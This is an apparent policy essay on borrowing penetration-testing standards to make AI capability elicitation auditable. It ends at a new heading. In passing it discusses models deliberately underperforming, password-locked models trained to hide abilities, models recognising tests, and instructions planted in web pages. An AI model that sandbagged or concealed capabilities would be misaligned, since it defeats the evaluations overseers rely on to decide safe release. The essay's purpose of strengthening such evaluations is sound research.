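# Penetration testing standards as models for specifying AI capability elicitation

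## Penetration testing, red teaming and capability elicitation

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope, to find and demonstrate weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. Banks, software firms and government departments have bought such tests for decades. Since 2000, practitioners, public agencies and legislators have written standards for what a tester may attack, how the tester should work and what the customer should receive.

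AI developers now do something comparable when they try to establish, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Asking the model a few plain questions settles little, because a model that fails at first may succeed when given better instructions, tools or more time. Capability elicitation is the technical work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. Guidelines for it call for strong effort, but they seldom specify how much, or how an outsider could check that it was made. Security testers faced the same problem earlier, and some of their standards contain requirements that an auditor can verify.

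### What the testers do

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the client agree on rules and goals and get management's approval before anyone touches the system. In the discovery phase, the testers map the network, identify the software running on it and check that software against databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the vulnerabilities they found. A first success often gives them only partial access, so they return to discovery with what they have learned and try again from the new position.

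A tester examining an online shop might find an outdated plug-in on its web server. She could use the plug-in to read a configuration file, then use a password from that file to open the customer database. Most penetration tests look for chains like this, in which several vulnerabilities together give more access than any one of them would alone.

A red team test imitates a particular kind of adversary pursuing set objectives, usually without the defenders' knowledge. A bank's testers might study a criminal gang that steals through payment systems, send forged emails to the treasury staff as the gang would, and try to reach the point where they could release a fraudulent payment. Only a small control team inside the bank would know about the test, so it would also measure whether the security staff notice the attack and how they respond. According to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European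 Central Bank's framework for such tests, an ordinary penetration test gives a detailed view of technical faults, often in a single system, but does not assess a full attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

Covert testing takes longer and costs more because testers must slow their scans to stay unnoticed. Scarfone and colleagues warn that it also leaves many vulnerabilities unidentified. Its purpose is to show what damage an adversary could do, and testers need only one open route to show that.

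Elicitation, by contrast, measures what a model can do. The methods used by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) include putting the model inside an agent scaffold (software that guides it through repeated steps of decision and refinement) and having several copies of the model criticise one another's answers. Suppose testers ask a model to find a flaw in a program and get a wrong answer. They then let it run the program, read the error messages and make fifty attempts, and it finds the flaw. The model is the same throughout, but the second set-up gives a better measurement of its ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, assessments of the most advanced models typically test whether a model can assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research by itself.

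A penetration tester tries to get past defences, while an elicitation team tries to measure a model's abilities. The developer may help the team by supplying a version of the model without the refusal training and filters that normally stop it from giving harmful help. Testing whether those safeguards hold is a separate task, and it is more like penetration testing.

The names of these tests can be confusing. EU law uses "threat-led penetration testing" to mean a red team test, and "AI red-teaming" is used for many different activities. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research literature and six exercises at AI companies and public events. They found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, what should be tested, what resources testers should have or what testers should disclose.

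Some of the same researchers later argued for bringing AI red-teaming closer to security red-teaming. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) treat AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of security red-teaming that has yet to adopt formal procedures such as rules of engagement. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when security testers agree what they will do, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. They also set out the opposing view that AI systems differ fundamentally from other software and that borrowed structure would hold back a fast-changing field.

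### The security documents and whom they bind

A group of practitioners began the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) in early 2009, after a discussion about whether penetration tests had any value. They wrote in PTES's *FAQ* that businesses were getting low-quality work and that they wanted buyers to be able to demand a baseline. One of them, announcing a first public draft, complained that penetration testing "had no definition" in the industry (Kennedy (2011), in *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released*). The finished version has seven sections, running from the first conversations with the client to the report. In PTES's *High Level Organization of the Standard*, the group also promised a second version with levels of intensity, so that a client could state how sophisticated an adversary it expected. PTES has no legal force, so a client who wants it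 must write it into the contract.

**OSSTMM 3.** The Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM), a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual, first published in December 2000. The current version, *OSSTMM 3* (2010), covers tests of people, buildings, wireless links, telecommunications and data networks, and combines the findings into a single security score. It too is voluntary. To have ISECOM certify a test, an analyst must sign a report showing what the test covered and what it left out, but need not show that anyone followed the whole manual.

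**NIST SP 800-115** (Scarfone et al., 2008) is a security testing guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies, though anyone else may use it voluntarily. A US statute requires the agencies to test their security at least once a year. The guide explains the available techniques but lets each agency choose among them, so an agency may have to test but still have wide freedom to decide how rigorously.

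**The EU's TLPT regulation.** The ECB's TIBER-EU framework dates from 2018, according to *Threat Led Penetration Testing* (2025), a presentation by the consultancy Iason. National authorities adopt it voluntarily. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which fills in the testing rules of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, made the framework's main features law for part of the financial sector. The firms it covers include the largest banks and any payment institution that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the two preceding years, though an authority can exempt a firm whose risk does not justify a test. Covered firms must undergo a test at least every three years, with an attack phase of at least twelve weeks, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

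The last document, the **Common Criteria**, covers products such as smart cards and security software. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the drafters finished version 1.0 in 1996, and a later version became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. By then, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had signed an arrangement on recognising certificates. The manufacturer states which security requirements its product should meet and how much assurance it seeks. An accredited laboratory then examines the product against that statement, partly by judging how much effort a successful attack would take. *EUCC*, a page by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on the European version of the scheme, explains that the laboratory does the testing and a separate certification body issues the certificate. Certification is voluntary unless another regulation requires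 it.

These documents bind testers in quite different ways. PTES and OSSTMM are methods, and a tester who departs from one answers to the client at most. Many testers treat them as reading matter. Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, cite a 2015 survey of 32 penetration testing providers in which ten named OSSTMM as an influence on their own methodology, six named PTES and three named the NIST guide. (Albrecht and Jensen themselves think that practitioners should abandon OSSTMM, whose score they regard as an empty abstraction.)

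Under the TLPT regulation, a public authority takes part in every phase of the test and checks compliance. A firm that breaks the rules risks losing the attestation, the authority's signed statement that the test met the requirements. The ECB says a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail result, so a firm doesn't fail even if the testers break in, and the official scrutiny falls on how the parties ran the test. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, the manufacturer wants a certificate and gets it only if the product satisfies the evaluators.

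This difference matters more to anyone hoping to regulate elicitation than how old or well known a document is, because even when a method is excellent, outsiders may have no right to check whether a tester followed it.

### When a test finds nothing

If a penetration tester reports a way into the payroll system, the client can confirm it by repeating the steps, so the tester's effort matters little. But the client can't tell from a report of no findings whether the system is secure or the tester stopped too early.

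Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the system has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the chance that these testers would find such a flaw if it existed. Assume that they never report a flaw that is not there. After a clean report, the chance that the system has a flaw anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

If *p* is one half, finding no flaws lowers the probability that one exists to about 9 per cent for testers who would catch nine flaws in ten, but only to 44 per cent for testers who would catch one in five. The two teams may hand over identical reports. Nobody can observe *d* directly, so a reader has to infer it from the testers' time, skill, access and tools.

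Scarfone and colleagues observe that penetration tests often have a narrow scope because testers have limited resources, especially time, whereas malicious attackers can take as long as they need. Time also constrains AI testing. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers had limited time and concentrated on the kinds of harm that were easy to produce. Risks that took more work to elicit may have gone untested.

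In AI, this failure is called under-elicitation, which means testing a model with so little effort or skill that its measured ability falls below what users or attackers could reach. A low token limit can cause it. For 211 software engineering tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plotted the fewest tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) any observed AI agent had used to solve each task against the time the task takes a human. Longer tasks needed more tokens. An evaluator who sets one fixed limit for every task therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on a long task may mean only that the run ended too soon. This systematically understates ability on long tasks, which are probably the ones that most resemble a real intrusion.

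The effect of elicitation is hard to predict. The Alignment Forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls its effectiveness "a messy empirical question", but there is evidence that the effect can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR on certain agentic tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. The audit concludes that a capability claim describes only a test configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited. That seems right, especially for claims that a model *cannot* do something.

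Developers nevertheless rely on such claims when they decide how to release a model. Many have published safety frameworks in which they name thresholds of dangerous capability and promise stronger precautions for any model that reaches one. A model that tests below the threshold is released without those precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to carry out in-depth evaluations, with fine-tuning, tools and careful prompting, if preliminary ones "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". The developer therefore promises thorough elicitation only if the preliminary evaluations raise a doubt. If a weak preliminary test finds nothing, the in-depth evaluation never takes place, and no later result will show that the first was wrong. The reviewers gave this framework half marks for justifying its elicitation, because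 the developer had not connected its methods to the effort that real attackers might make.

Better testing may reduce the problem, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are still not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. For now, readers of a negative result need to know how hard the testers tried, and they usually have only the testers' own account of this.

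The practical question is which requirements in the security standards turn "try hard" into something an outsider can check. Compliance with them has to leave evidence. An auditor can check a minimum duration against dated logs, or a requirement for five years' experience against a CV, but can do very little with an instruction to elicit strongly. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for AI red teams that covers much of the right ground, including whether the exercise has a time limit, how much computation the testers have and whether their resources realistically match the adversary's. But these are questions rather than requirements, so a team can answer them honestly whether it spent two days or three months.

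Fixing the steps of a test before studying the target is also risky, Albrecht and Jensen point out, because the tester may miss whatever the steps leave out. In their example, a method does not cover IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, so the tester will miss attacks that travel over IPv6 unless they depart from the method on their own initiative. An auditor could confirm that the tester completed every step and still not notice the gap.

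## What AI elicitation guidelines require today

Four main texts can be used to check whether a developer elicited a model properly. The oldest is a set of example guidelines that METR, the evaluation organisation, published in 2024 for tests of what a model can do on its own. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* followed in 2025 and summarises a checklist for the institute's own researchers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, covers testing in Appendix 3 of its safety chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The newest is *Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators. The Network's ten members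 include the EU, Britain and the United States.

An outsider could check some of the clauses in these texts from records such as dated logs, and two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer. Other clauses need a specialist to read what the model did and judge it. Nobody can check a third kind of clause when the test ends, usually because it depends on what a more skilled or persistent team would have achieved.

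### Keeping practice tasks and test tasks apart

METR has evaluators improve the model's prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a development set of tasks, then measure the model on a test set they didn't use in that work. Otherwise, a team could tailor its prompt to the test tasks, and the score would not show how the model would do on others.

The International Network divides the test items into three sets. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the other 20 to 30 per cent for the result they report. A benchmark of 100 questions might be split into sets of 3, 75 and 22. Evaluators should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should record the settings they discarded and keep full logs, along with the versions of the model and test code.

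An auditor can check most of this from records, by comparing the task lists for overlap and using the log labels to identify tuning runs. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. A small final set limits what a failure can prove. If a model fails all 22 reserved questions, its true success rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 13 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

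None of these records shows how much effort a team made, though. A team that tried two prompts and documented both meets the requirement as fully as a team that tried and documented two hundred.

The Network's document also leaves out tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. It refers evaluators who run such tests to METR's 2024 protocol and a few other works. Agent tests matter most for assessing hacking and automated research, so METR's protocol is still important despite its age.

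### Deciding which failures to fix

METR's most distinctive idea is to have evaluators sort a model's failures by cause. Evaluators first give the model the best available scaffolding and tools, including at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. They then read the failed runs on the development set to find out why each one failed.

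A *spurious* failure is unrelated to the model's ability and easy to fix. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or a bug may cut off the end of its instructions. Evaluators must address every spurious failure, even during the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the model continue from there (much as security testers use a leg-up), or count the run as a success.

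A *real* failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to fix it on the development set, but it counts against the model if it appears in the final test.

METR calls the remaining cases *trade-offs*. For example, a model might check each step so carefully that it exhausts its token budget, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators may treat a trade-off as spurious, or they may work on it during development and let any later failures stand.

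Development work ends when the evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure and all other major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the top five. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to a rule for when a tester has done enough. An auditor can check whether the team addressed five causes, but the count depends on how the team groups its failures, since trouble with reading web pages could be one cause or six.

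METR also describes how a third party could review the work by reading transcripts of the final runs. For each failed run, the reviewer checks for a summary of what went wrong and confirms that the guidelines allowed the evaluators to leave the failure unfixed. For example, METR lists it as a spurious failure when a model does half a task and suggests that a person finish the rest, so a reviewer who finds this among the failed runs has found a breach of the guidelines.

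Other failures are harder to classify. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model gives up with plenty of its token budget left, but as a trade-off if the model abandons a particular approach too easily. A single transcript could easily fit both descriptions. METR suggests that, among other signs, a spurious failure should recur, and an attentive person without special expertise should be able to notice and correct it. Competent reviewers could still disagree, so the review remains a matter of expert judgement. Reviewers also can't tell from the transcripts whether a more skilful team would have overcome a failure that the evaluating team recorded as real.

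When METR published the guidelines, it had not tried the method in full or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure form natural groups. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look for egregious failures and fix them. Much of their checklist is ordinary experimental practice: set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and report both positive and negative results in a common format. An auditor could confirm these steps from files. The advice on prompts and scaffolds is harder to audit. For example, researchers should exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, but they can't prove that they have. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and has a working group to coordinate them. That description fits a young field, but outsiders can't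 hold researchers to these norms while they are still changing.

### How much effort is enough

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Under Appendix 3 of the EU Code, developers must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and must minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. This applies to the full assessment before release, but not to lighter evaluations during development. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as best. An auditor therefore has to know what the leading developers currently do, and developers don't publish all of it. The auditor can start from the description of its elicitation methods that each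 developer must give the EU's AI Office. The clause avoids a fixed list of techniques, which would soon have gone out of date.

The Code also requires developers to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario, meaning the people who might use the model to cause harm. But developers write these scenarios themselves, and the appendix doesn't specify the actors' budget, headcount or deadline. If the scenario features a lone amateur, a developer can meet the requirement with a fairly weak test.

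The requirements on theft are much more specific. Developers must protect their models against several kinds of intruder. The glossary describes one of them, the outside attacker who does not work for a state, as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. These attackers already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target. Security testers can plan around that description, and an auditor can compare the testers' resources with it.

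These figures would not apply directly to elicitation. Someone who has stolen a model can retrain it, which a person using it through a website usually can't do, and a biological attack may require biologists more than hackers. These differences are a reason to write separate figures for each scenario, but the guidelines contain no figures at all.

The Code requires that evaluators have adequate time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. Elicitation gets only part of this time, because the evaluators also have to design or adapt the tests, debug them and analyse the results. An auditor can easily check the dates, but a developer that allowed 12 days could reply that the figure is only an example. The Code also doesn't specify how many people should be working. Ten attackers put in about 650 person-days over three months, while four evaluators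 put in 80 over 20 business days. The Code's qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, are likewise only "indicative".

The most precise rule on resources, from a companion protocol by METR, is that the computing budget for a task should be at least twice the cost of paying a human to do it. If a task takes a specialist eight hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $1,600 of computation. An auditor can check this with only the task's documentation and the bill. Because METR set the minimum in money, the model gets more tokens as their price falls. However, an attacker could spend more than $1,600 on the same task.

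METR designed the whole protocol so that a small team could finish it in about a month for a few million dollars, but this was a goal to keep the work practical, not a minimum. The Network sets no minimum either, and it leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

Some signs of weak effort appear in the scores. METR warns that a low success rate on easy tasks may point to poor elicitation. It also warns evaluators against using their discretion to exclude or rerun faulty runs in a way that lowers the total score, and it treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. An auditor who has all the runs can calculate both the success rate on easy tasks and the change in the total score.

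METR's basic test of adequacy is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. After testing, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically, and that any safety margin they calculated is sufficient. An auditor can confirm that the evaluators signed the declaration but not that they believe it, so METR suggests assessing declarations afterwards, by having another team try to beat the score or by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. If a second team doubles the score, the declaration was wrong, even if it was sincere, but a failure to improve the score is weaker evidence that it was right, because the second team may have been no better than the first.

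Evaluators can also test their own procedure in advance. METR recommends applying it to a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable, and suggests trying a "password-locked" model, which its trainers have taught to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The reason for doing so comes out clearly in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from a safe one. If the procedure finds nothing, the strength of that evidence is

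κ = | log₂ [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)] |.

Evidence for safety is measured in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If the procedure never raises a false alarm, *q*₀ is zero and *q*₁ corresponds to *d*, the penetration testers' detection rate. A clean result then provides 3.3 bits if *q*₁ is 0.9, but 0.3 bits if it is 0.2. Measuring *q*₁ requires a model known to have the ability.

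With such a model, an outsider could measure how well a team elicits capabilities instead of taking the team's word for it. But METR asks only for a score in line with "reasonable expectations" and sets no detection rate. A team that does well on a password-locked model might also do badly on an ordinary one, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than ones nobody has yet elicited.

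Sorted by what an outsider would need, the main clauses come out as follows.

| Clause | Text | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use different tasks for tuning and for the final score | METR; International Network | Records: compare the task lists |
| Document each change, its reason and its effect | International Network | Records: read the logs |
| Set a baseline and run a pilot study | AI Security Institute | Records: read the experiment files |
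| Allow computation worth twice the human labour | METR | Records: compare the bill with the task's documentation |
| Allow adequate time, for example 20 business days | EU Code | Records for the dates; judgement if the test was shorter |
| Address the five main causes of failure | METR | Judgement: decide what counts as one cause |
| Leave only permitted kinds of failure in the final score | METR | Judgement: read the transcripts |
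| Use state-of-the-art elicitation | EU Code | Judgement: know what other developers do |
| Match the tools and scaffolding of expected use | EU Code | Judgement: compare the test with product plans |
| Match the capabilities of misuse actors | EU Code | Not checkable unless someone specifies the actors' resources |
| Exhaust useful prompting techniques | AI Security Institute | Not checkable: the list has no end |
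| Declare that no easy, dramatic improvement is known | METR | Not checkable at signing; a second team may refute it later |

Most of the clauses that records can settle concern tidy experimental practice. METR's rule on computation is the clearest exception.

### The American drafts

NIST has been drafting voluntary guidance in its AI 800 series. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered AI 800-1, reached its second public draft in January 2025. The consultation closed that March, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* listed no later step as of December 2025. METR, which had already published its own guidelines, responded to a draft of AI 800-1 by proposing fuller guidance on elicitation, according to PulseAugur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*.

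The International Network explains that a newer draft, AI 800-2, covers elicitation under the name "performance optimisation". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft deals with automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST's *New Report* introduced AI 800-3, which adds statistical models for benchmark results. Better statistics can show how uncertain a score is, but they can't recover successes that poor prompting prevented.

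In August 2026, NIST released a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, which presumably leaves the organisation to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. British guidance is unfinished too. In October 2026, AISI published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them.

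### What developers promise and report

Developers' own safety frameworks do little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks, partly on whether they justified their elicitation methods against what real attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90 per cent on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 per cent each, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that testers should match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but they gave no quantities.

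The companies scored lower on related criteria. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for explaining how later improvements, such as fine-tuning or better scaffolding, would affect their assessments. None scored above 25 per cent for having outsiders vet or contribute to its testing protocols.

A high mark shows only that the reviewers found commitments in the documents. They did not assess how good those commitments were or whether the company kept them. OpenAI earned its 90 per cent with an expert account of several elicitation strategies, but describing strategies does not specify how much work to put into them.

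Some companies disclose more when they report on finished tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about particular models with the elicitation clause of the EU Code. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, but outsiders have nothing to check.

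Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported some techniques, but the number of attempts varied. Anthropic gave results for 5 attempts at long-form virology questions, OpenAI for 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind for 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. The tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the number of attempts can change the result considerably. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts, about 22 per cent in 12, and about 64 per cent in 50.

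OpenAI also reported custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", without specifying which tests used which technique. Google DeepMind was more exact about its tests of machine-learning research, reporting 43 runs of 45 minutes in one set-up and 16 runs of two hours in another, or about 32 hours in total for each set-up. An auditor with the logs could confirm these totals, but none of the four guidelines specifies a number of hours to compare them with.

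## Scope and rules of engagement

A minimum number of testing hours would be of little use without a record of which system the testers worked on. Testers who spend thirty-two hours on a model with tools and no refusal training are measuring something quite different from testers who spend the same time on the public chatbot.

Security testers put the scope and rules of engagement in writing before they start. The scope lists the systems, versions and routes of attack that the test covers and excludes. The rules of engagement set out the permissions, prohibitions, contacts and stopping conditions. An auditor can later compare both with the testers' logs. A description written after the results are in is less useful, because the testers can leave out whatever went badly.

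### Agreeing on the targets

PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* calls scope one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a penetration test. The tester and client hold a scoping meeting, usually after signing the contract, to discuss only what to test. They discuss prices and rules of engagement in separate meetings, because a discussion of all three easily becomes muddled.

The client also answers a questionnaire for each type of test. For a network test, it gives the number of internal and external addresses, any firewalls that could affect the results, and the hours when testers may work. It also decides whether testers who break into a machine should look for more vulnerabilities there, try to gain full control or try to crack the stored passwords. For a test of a building, the client says whether the guards carry weapons and whether testers may pick locks. System administrators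 point out machines that tend to crash and any systems that the organisation doesn't own.

The client then lists the targets by network address or domain name. Some clients resist because a real attacker would have to find the network unaided. PTES says it would be ideal for testers to do the same, but it puts the legal danger first. A tester who guesses at the boundary may break into a machine belonging to a hospital or government agency, so testers must confirm that the client owns every target before they attack it.

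The systems in a penetration test often have more than one owner. A retailer might run its website on a cloud provider's machines and pay another company to manage its firewall. The retailer can't give permission for either company, so under PTES the tester must also get the cloud provider's consent and a contact there in case a flaw affects the provider's other customers. AI evaluators have the same problem when they test agents. An agent might use a search engine, a code repository and a rented server, each with a different owner, and the model's developer can consent only for its own systems.

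Scope also affects how hard testers work. In one PTES example, a client pays $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. At the same rate, a tester would earn only $1,000 for a single critical application, which takes far more work per address, and an underpaid firm has a motive to test less thoroughly. An AI evaluator who charges a flat fee per task might likewise be tempted to skimp on long agent tasks.

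Clients often ask for more work once testing begins. PTES treats this scope creep mainly as a threat to the testing firm's income. The contract should therefore fix start and end dates and an hourly rate for extra work, and both sides should sign a description of any addition before the testers start on it. The signatures also protect the testers legally, because informal requests make it hard to establish later who agreed to what.

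In AI evaluations, a shrinking scope may be more worrying. A team might drop a tool that keeps failing, or switch to a newer version of the model halfway through. Requiring both sides to sign for any change would create a record of those decisions too.

### What the tester and the target know

ISECOM's OSSTMM defines the scope of a test more systematically. The analyst first identifies the assets that need protection, then the defences and services around them, and finally everything else that keeps them working, including suppliers and electricity. The analyst then divides the test by direction, such as from outside to inside or from one department to another, and by five channels: human, physical, wireless, telecommunications and data networks. Each channel needs a separate test in each direction, so three directions would require fifteen tests. ISECOM accepts that testers in practice choose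 channels to suit their expertise and equipment, but requires them to record precisely what they did not test.

A similar grid would suit AI models. People can reach a model through a chat window, a programming interface or a fine-tuning service. An attacker might also plant instructions in a web page the model reads, or steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The grid would have a row for each route and a column for each dangerous capability, so an auditor could see from the empty cells which combinations nobody had tested.

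ISECOM also classifies tests by what the tester and the target know about each other.

| Test type | What the tester knows beforehand | What the target knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing about defences, assets or channels | All the details |
| Double blind | Nothing about defences, assets or channels | Not the scope, channels or directions of attack |
| Gray box | Some of the defences and assets, all the channels | All the details |
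| Double gray box | Some of the defences and assets, all the channels | The scope and time frame only |
| Tandem | All the details | All the details |
| Reversal | The target's processes and security in full | Nothing about what, how or when |

In a blind test, the results depend heavily on the tester's own skill. If a report doesn't identify the type, ISECOM wants outside reviewers to assume that the test was blind, the type it considers least valuable for a thorough assessment. Readers of AI evaluations could adopt a similar default. If a developer did not disclose what access the evaluators had, readers would assume the least, and a developer who wanted credit for a stronger test would have to describe it. Nobody would need legal powers to apply this rule. (The target's knowledge is harder to translate, since a model may recognise a test without anyone telling it.)

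ISECOM's 42 rules of engagement cover testing work from sales to reporting. A testing firm may not frighten customers into buying, or offer free services if it fails to break in. Testers may not attack anything without the owner's explicit written permission. They must first test without special privileges, even if the client has provided them. They may not leave the client less secure than before.

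### The NIST template, field by field

NIST's testing guide (Scarfone et al.) includes a template for rules of engagement. Once signed, the rules authorise testers to do things that the organisation's policies normally forbid, such as attacking its computers.

The *introduction* identifies the organisation, the testers and the purpose of the test. It sets the boundaries in terms of actions and expected outcomes, states the assumptions on both sides, and lists the risks and measures to reduce them. It also outlines the rest of the document.

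Under *logistics*, the parties name every tester and the key people on the client's side. They set the schedule, including working hours, and where the testers may work. If the testers will visit the client's site, this part also covers badges, escorts and rooms they may not enter. The parties list the hardware and software and agree on a way to tell the testers' machines from the client's own.

The *communication strategy* covers routine meetings and incidents. The guide advises the parties to agree during planning on when to halt the test, what the testers should do if they damage the network or find signs of a real attacker, and how the test can resume, including when and with whose authorisation.

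The *target* section lists the systems that testers may attack and those they may not (the "exclude list"). A client might exclude its payroll database if an interruption would stop people being paid. Anyone else who owns part of the network usually has to consent in writing.

The section on *testing execution* covers nontechnical and technical work. For the nontechnical work, the parties approve any interviews in advance and identify the policies that testers will read. For the technical work, they decide which techniques to allow, whether testers may install, change or run files, and what must happen to those files afterwards. The guide calls for a very specific plan. If testers will crack passwords, for example, the plan should state whether they will capture the passwords from network traffic or copy them from a system file. Prohibitions should leave "no room for interpretation". This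 section also has rules for storing, sending and destroying data, since a list of vulnerabilities would be useful to an attacker.

Under *reporting*, the parties agree on the contents and frequency of reports. At least the test team leader and the client's senior management sign the *signature page* to confirm that they understand the scope and boundaries.

An auditor could check much of this in an afternoon, for instance by searching the logs for addresses on the exclude list. But the template has no minimum values, so two parties could fill in every field and still authorise a test too small to find anything.

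### Rules that an authority enforces

The US Department of Defense (DoD) and the EU have gone further and set some of the contents by rule. The instruction *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (DoD, 2024) overrides conflicting provisions in an earlier instruction and manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even an accredited red team needs an official's authorisation to enter particular networks for a specific event.

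The teams have three roles, each with different permissions. A team that tests equipment the department is buying can work openly with the system's owners. A team that assesses a live network works covertly, and only a few "trusted agents" know what it is doing. A team that plays the enemy in a military exercise may disrupt operations if the exercise's controllers authorise it. Trusted agents sign non-disclosure agreements. US Cyber Command tracks the teams' activities so that defenders don't mistake them for real attacks. Many of the detailed restrictions are in Cyber Command's separate Standing Ground Rules.

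After a test, the organisation that DoD's team attacked must destroy any records of the team's addresses and technical signatures, lift any blocks on those addresses and report that it has finished. Otherwise, its defenders could recognise the same team next time. Similarly, if test questions and transcripts get into the next AI model's training data, that model may answer from memory, so the rules for AI testing should require the developer to keep them out.

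Under the European Commission's TLPT regulation, a bank lists all its critical or important functions and explains why it included or excluded each one. For every function in scope, it names the supporting computer systems, any outside supplier, the countries involved and the preliminary objectives, or "flags", that testers will try to reach. The bank's management body and the authority must approve the scope document.

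The testers then write a plan that lists the techniques they may and may not use and sets ethical limits on deceiving staff. To change the schedule, scope, targets or flags, they need approval from the leader of the bank's control team and from the authority's test managers. Their final report must list every deviation from the plan.

The regulation also bars testers and their intelligence provider from five acts:

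- unauthorised destruction of equipment
- uncontrolled changes to information or computer systems
- intentional disruption of critical or important functions
- unauthorised inclusion of systems outside the scope
- unauthorised disclosure of the results

When the test ends, the testers must tell the bank which accounts they compromised and securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained. They must remove back doors and other malware, and shut down the channels they used to control it. The European Commission's list of duties also includes "scope and date kill switches", which stop the testers' software from working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date.

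Under these provisions, the bank must keep documents that prove the testers' qualifications, experience and insurance, but this duty doesn't cover the clean-up or the prohibited acts. This is a weakness because an auditor may find it easier to confirm a tester's qualifications than to confirm that a back door was removed.

### Filling in the form for a model

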